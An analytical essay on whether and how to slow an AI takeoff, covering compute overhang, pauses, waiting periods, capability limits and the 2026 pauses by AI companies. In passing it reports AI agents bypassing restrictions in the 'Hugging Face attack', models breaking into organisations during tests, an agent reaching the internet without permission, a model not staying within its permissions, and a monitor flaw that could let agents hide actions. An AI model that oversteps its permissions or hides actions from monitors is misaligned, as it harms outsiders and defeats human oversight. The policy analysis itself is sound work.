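A delay can also make the later stages harder if it lets unused resources build up. Sandberg makes this argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), after he and Carl Shulman had just presented it in a talk. It concerns whether hardware or software is the last thing needed for human-level AI.

If hardware is the last obstacle, somebody will build the first such AI as soon as a large enough computer exists. The AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so they won't be able to run many copies. An intelligence explosion can therefore grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware at first.

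If software is the last obstacle, hardware keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing idea. By the time they find it, their computers are much more powerful than one human-level AI requires. They can immediately run many copies, or a much larger or faster version, so the explosion can be sudden. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to make a coherent case for a Singularity that is both late and smooth.

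Shulman and Sandberg (2010) wrote *Implications of a software-limited singularity* in response to predictions that cheap processing power would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg thought the evidence better supported the view that software was the obstacle. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested preparing institutions for a late breakthrough and perhaps even slowing Moore's law, though he doubted that anybody would want to slow it.

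Today's AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which suggests that they have little computing power to spare. This resembles the softer of Sandberg's cases. Pausing AI development could turn it into the sharper one, because chips would keep improving while companies waited. The AI Futures Project has warned of this risk from international agreements, and Gan reports that Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire.

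### When 100 times the needed compute is idle

Suppose the first AI able to take over AI research needs only 1% of its developer's compute, and the rest is idle. The developer can then run 100 copies on the first day. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research, so 100 copies would work only ten times as fast as one.

In the toy model, this raises *k* from 1 to 10. If it happens when *A* is 2, *A* goes to infinity after 18 days instead of six months. A three-month correction that starts the same day as the copies would finish more than two months too late. Here the overhang hardens the last stage more than permanently halving *k* would soften it.

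How long it takes to build up so much unused compute depends on what grows during a pause. If companies' total compute keeps doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows 100-fold in 3.3 years. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the pro-pause campaign group PauseAI, quotes a slower estimate from Nora Belrose, who considers only how much computing power a given sum will buy. That amount doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and at this rate a 100-fold gain takes almost 17 years.

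Unused compute can also speed up the later stages without a sudden jump. Suppose a laboratory in Gan's scenario pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff, learns nothing, and then resumes with the same share of a compute supply that has grown in the meantime. By his formulas, it finishes only about five months late. It also covers the second half of the capability scale in about two months instead of three, so the pause makes the end of the takeoff harder.

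Gan nevertheless finds that this pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory spends less time with the more dangerous systems. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance. Both results assume that the danger of moving to a stronger system depends on how much capability increases, not how fast. If rapid progress is itself disproportionately dangerous, for example because people can't respond in time, even an early pause might increase the risk.

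### Would a pause really create an overhang?

*Against argument from overhang risk*, a 2023 LessWrong post, distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the claim that it only makes a pause less helpful. The first claim needs much stronger evidence, because it requires progress after the pause to be so fast that people end up with less time to work with advanced systems than they would have had without the pause.

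The post argues that this is unlikely, because a pause would reduce demand for everything that progress depends on. Companies would buy fewer chips, investors would build fewer factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these steps depend on earlier ones, so developers could not catch up on all of them at once when the pause ended.

One commenter replied that chip makers have other customers, such as video gamers, and that demand for running existing AI models would keep rising. The commenter estimated that better chips alone would give 64 times as much compute per dollar after three years, and that better algorithms and larger budgets would raise the total gain to about 32,000 times. The 64-fold estimate assumes that chips improve fourfold every year, but at the rate Belrose cites, they would improve only about 2.3-fold in three years. The commenter's stronger objection is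 that a pause would probably apply only to the largest training runs, so researchers could keep finding better algorithms and save them until it ended.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds no historical examples. This is some evidence against a sudden catch-up, but it is weak because people have rarely held a technology back while an input it depended on improved as fast as computer chips have.

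AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for AI progress after a pause. Progress might catch up with the curve it would have followed anyway, which would largely erase the early delay. Or it might resume at its old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause, in which case the later stages would be no slower than before. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Neither possibility by itself makes the later stages softer, though the second gives people extra time to prepare.

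### Preventing the overhang

PauseAI wants a pause to also cover relevant improvements in computing power, so that there is less new hardware to exploit when the pause ends. Another commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that such a delay would be hard to reverse. If a large chip factory opens five years late, the lost time takes longer to make up than a delay in software. A hardware pause would therefore come closer to a lasting change than a ban on training runs would. It would also be more disruptive, since ordinary products need advanced chips too.

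Another reply is that chips not used to develop stronger AI need not sit idle. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, incentives should move compute and staff from it to serving users and building new applications. This would preserve some of the benefits of AI and pay for the chips. But a company may be able to move those chips back to research as soon as the rules allow it. In one of Gan's examples, a rule cuts research from 50% of compute to 7.7% and slows it by a factor of about 2.5. If the rule ends overnight, research immediately speeds up by the same factor, even though no chip was idle. Compute that serves customers is a smaller threat only if something keeps it there, such as long contracts or a gradual end to the limits.

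Plan A leaves a large stock of compute in place for years, a stock Davidson has compared to "dry tinder". According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan addresses this risk partly through "mutually assured compute destruction", which, as the name suggests, would let each side destroy the other's chips. That might deter a country from using the stock to break the agreement, but it would help less if both countries decided to resume at full speed.

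Researchers can also keep working during a pause, and their choice of work affects the later stages. If they improve algorithms for building stronger AI, they add an overhang of ideas to the overhang of chips. If they learn how to make AI safer, the later stages become less dangerous even if they are just as fast. The two kinds of research are often hard to tell apart, so the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish most of the work they do with compute reserved for safety. Competitors would then benefit from any advance in capability, so companies would have less reason to pursue such advances and call them safety research.

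Gan combines safety research with a lasting limit on the compute used for AI development. In his scenario, a laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for a year. Its total compute quadruples during that year, so it can then develop AI at the original pace with one eighth of its compute instead of half. It puts the rest into safety and finishes exactly a year late. The last stretch takes as long as before, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2% if safety research is as productive as he assumes, or to 8% if it is only about 70% as productive. Customers get no service until the takeoff ends in month 30. The laboratory must also keep development to one eighth of its compute until the end, even though returning to half would immediately double its pace under Gan's assumption about research speed.

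## Which measures could slow the early stages, and have they held?

People who want to slow a takeoff can limit the computing power used for AI research, slow the use of AI to build better AI, or ban developers from building or releasing certain systems. An alternative is to leave the pace alone and try to make people respond faster. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraining AI capabilities as one of three factors in developing advanced AI safely, along with making progress in safety research and evaluating risks.

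Each of the main proposals acts on a particular part of the process and would stop working at a particular point.

| Measure | What it acts on | When it stops working | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying human intelligence | People's response time | When AI outpaces even amplified people | Nobody |
| Limits on compute | Experiments and training runs | When dangerous systems need little compute | Chip makers and data-centre owners |
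| Human approval of research steps | The speed of each round of the loop | When AI can evade the check, or people approve what they don't understand | Every leading developer |
| A minimum wait before a new model does AI research | Generation time | When older models or small updates can keep the loop going | Every leading developer |
| Monthly speed limits and pauses at thresholds | The capability of new systems | When nobody can measure capability reliably | Every leading developer and its testers |
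| Bans on some methods of self-improvement | One route to better AI | When another route works as well | Everyone able to use the method |
| A worldwide halt | All development of stronger AI | When small groups can continue in secret | Every government with enough chips |

### Making people faster

Vinge saw very good arguments that banning kinds of research is futile. In his 2005 talk, he suggested amplifying human intelligence instead, through biology or closer links between people and computers. Thousands of researchers were already working on this, many without thinking about the Singularity, so the plan didn't require anyone to change their work. Vinge conceded that it might not slow the transition, but he hoped it would let researchers keep up with events near the point of runaway and retain some thoughtful control over them.

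Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that people are the wrong creatures to make more powerful, because they carry millions of years of evolutionary "bloody baggage", while designers could give machines much less destructive inclinations. Vinge agreed that this was a real danger. To reduce it, he suggested that governments encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and that as many people as possible share the benefits. He thought humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

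AI tools now amplify human researchers to some extent, which Vinge hoped would soften the takeoff. So far, amplification appears to have raised the pace instead. METR's best guess is that AI has sped up Anthropic's work mainly by helping its human researchers. Amplification would soften a takeoff only if it helped the people who test and govern AI more than it helped the people who build it.

### Limits on compute

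Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas, and a limit on compute slows research as long as experiments need large computers. But algorithms keep improving, so the same model needs less compute over time. If efficiency triples each year, as in one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a model that needs a whole data centre today will need about 4% of it in three years and less than 0.5% in five. A government would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting more and smaller sites.

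The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Anthropic wants regulators to review their criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds. The company thinks the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also supports limits on China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such limits slow the companies that are behind, which might let the leading American companies slow down without falling behind themselves. The limits soften a takeoff only if the leading companies do slow down.

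### Checkpoints and waiting periods

According to the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the biggest question in the current debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Ord lists possible restrictions: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a limit on monthly capability gains, pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Laws, industry agreements or a company's own rules could impose them.

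Requiring human approval may slow the most capable systems most. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose promising hypotheses more often, but every agent needed the same time for a given test. In a digital setting, a very intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When the simulation added ten steps that required slow authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times. The very intelligent agent spent little time testing bad hypotheses, so waiting for authorisation took up a larger share of its time.

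The simulated agents could not bypass the authorisation, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did bypass their restrictions. Luuk also warns that delays protect people less in purely digital work, which includes most AI research, and recommends building physical steps into such systems.

Amodei proposes a waiting period before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic adopted a 14-day version, which still allows its staff to use the model for safety work. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

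A minimum wait limits how many generations can follow one another in a year, provided each generation needs the one before it. The figures in the table are based on each generation doubling capability. They are upper limits because they leave out training time. The nine-month wait is the AI Futures Project's option.

| Minimum wait | Most generations in a year | Most growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
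| 14 days | 26 | About 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |
| 9 months | 1.3 on average | About 2.5 times |

A 14-day wait would therefore rule out infinite growth but not a hard takeoff. It would have little effect today, adding at most 12% if a generation takes four months, but it would double a generation that took only two weeks. A waiting period slows the process most when it is fastest, unlike the fixed limits on research compute, which add most of their delay early.

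Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Delayed neutrons are a closer comparison, because a wait only lengthens the time between generations and leaves each model just as good at improving the next. A wait loses its effect if AI can keep improving without the delayed model. The previous model can go on doing research in the meantime. A company could also make many small updates, none of which counts as a new frontier model, or describe capability research as safety work.

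### Agreeing on a measure

A speed limit requires a measure of capability, and the choice of measure can change how strict the limit is. A limit of 10% a month allows about threefold growth a year. The same limit on the rating of a chess program rated 2,000 would allow a gain of 200 points in the first month, which roughly triples the program's odds of winning. Pauses at thresholds have a similar problem, because somebody has to notice when a system crosses one.

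Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, which would give regulators a quantity they can measure in days but would not slow anything directly. He most wants these reports for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. A minimum generation time would not require regulators to prove first that an explosion is under way. A rule that did require such proof could come too late, since measurements over a limited period can't provide it.

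The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes a plan that OpenAI published on 30 November to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI has suggested basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, so Vinge's amplification would in effect raise it.

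OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its figures from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The plan also leaves open where to set the first limit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

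### A worldwide halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would affect every stage at once, without anyone having to choose a safe speed. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* similarly argues, on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI, that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI and not just its deployment. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because the agents came from internal tests. By contrast, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, expects research to continue at the same speed while companies withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse but would not stop the self-improvement loop.

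A national law could partly halt the development of superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent American ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Developers in other countries could continue unless their own governments also banned it.

Enforcing a halt gets harder as chips and algorithms improve. Inspectors might begin with a few enormous data centres, move on to small private ones and eventually have to watch personal computers. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed for enforcement would create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. That risk grows with the number of computers inspectors have to monitor, so it is smaller while dangerous AI still needs large, visible installations. A halt that used this period to make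 AI safe would need much less surveillance than an indefinite one.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories sought government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. They were asking for the means to slow down later if necessary.

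Dean W. Ball, who signed the letter, said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Pacing could succeed on Ball's terms and still leave governments with less time to respond than they have now. Another supporter, in *We Should Slow Down* (2026), wanted more time for society to adapt and feared that competition and debt would drive the two leading companies to rush ahead.

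Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind in September. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could act together against outsiders. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

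His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

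Only the second and third steps could directly slow AI development. The evaluators make those steps easier to enforce, because a company has less reason to keep its commitments if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping theirs. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he expected an extra year or two of research on them to reduce the risk greatly. This fits Gan's finding that the best time for a safety pause may come after the takeoff has begun.

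It is unclear whether the American government could soon impose a pace on AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks it could do so with essentially no further preparation. A critic replies that no existing law gives the government this power and that passing a new one would take too long. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) suggests that the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, might be more willing to pass a law, but President Trump could veto it.

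### Objections to pacing

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* was also hostile, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a common slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay shows that a company can hold back a product when it finds a problem. But if the danger lies in the speed of the industry as a whole, delaying single products may not be enough, since a company can continue its research while it holds back a finished model.

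Some critics accept the need for limits but don't want AI companies to set them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to trusting the industry to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, distrusts the regulators as well. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei doesn't explain how to keep regulators' power in check, and that established companies could write rules that keep newcomers out.

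Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is an argument against a pause by one side. That argument leaves open whether a pause that included everybody would be desirable.

### From a weaker promise to the first stops

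In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy still committed the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, according to *What's Happening Now* (2026).

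In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down or pause together, as Quartz (2026) reports. It also said it would bring together governments, researchers and rivals over the following months to find out whether this could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Both decisions made restraint depend on what competitors did, but companies soon began to stop work on their own.

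| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by trial and error for models near release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
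| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent reached the internet without permission |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Concern about misuse |

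Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company slowed both development and releases. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the date when the largest run restarted, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's pauses. Both companies' pauses covered particular kinds of training and testing, so much of their other research could continue.

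In September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the companies might find it hard to agree. Each stop that followed was one company's own decision.

### The September pause

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest of these stops. It covered the training, evaluation and use with tools of the company's most capable models, so it affected the loop itself. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. The company also blocked internet access before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

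The pause thus gave OpenAI time for useful security work. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. But OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume and announced the restart only on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed. Until then, competitors and governments that relied on public statements could not have known whether the pause was still in force.

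On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Shelving a release slows self-improvement only if the company also stops using the model for research.

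### An accord and a dialogue

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. Such steps can expose a dangerous practice, but they don't limit how fast a company may improve its models.

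According to Punto Informatico, six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's to new Claude models since mid-October. thezvi welcomes these arrangements but says the companies have given evaluators less than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

On 25 September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a new dialogue. They planned another exchange by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A reporting channel can help governments respond to an incident faster. A dialogue might eventually produce limits on AI development, but talks alone do not slow it. Still, the two governments agreed to discuss the danger within weeks of rejecting Amodei's proposal.

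### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. This is the clearest case of a company slowing down without an incident forcing it to. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. But he had cited the Hugging Face attack in September as a reason for all companies to slow down, so the delay was still partly a response to another company's failure.

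The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It moved dozens of engineers from capability work to security, monitoring and similar jobs, and was about to move more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

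Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, which affects the self-improvement loop more directly than delaying a public release. Even so, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to METR's estimate from data gathered between August and October, after the company had begun to restrict some training. Partial restrictions can make particular activities safer without returning the overall pace to its earlier level.

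### Does competition make restraint impossible?

Vinge's argument about competition, which implies that a developer who holds back only lets somebody else get there first, is wrong in its strongest form. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models at what it called "a real competitive cost", and said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Anthropic delayed a new model soon after selling shares to the public, even though the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to The Straits Times.

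Competition may still limit how much restraint a company shows. Anthropic chose to wait 14 days, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends at least 60. The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

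The stops may instead have been short because the flaws were quick to repair. If OpenAI needed only 11 days to fix the ones it had found, it would have resumed just as soon without any competitors. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and outsiders couldn't check whether it had met them.

Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. But when Anthropic announced its delay in November, OpenAI proposed shared standards the same day and no delay of its own. So far, companies have copied outside evaluation, which demands less of them, more readily than delay.

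Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. The releases show that restraint at one company left a major rival free to advance. They don't show that Google took advantage of Anthropic's delay, because it may have planned them long before the delay was announced.

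Developers that hold back will also fall further behind if progress speeds up. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a rival's time horizon grows by about 7% during an 11-day pause and 30% during a six-week delay. If the doubling time fell to a month, it would grow by about 29% during the same pause and to about 2.6 times its starting length during the same delay. The stops of 2026 show that developers can hold back while people still direct most of the research, but they are weak evidence about whether companies would do so if progress were much faster.

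Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Extending the delay after a rival had clearly overtaken it would be stronger evidence against the competition argument than any of the stops so far.
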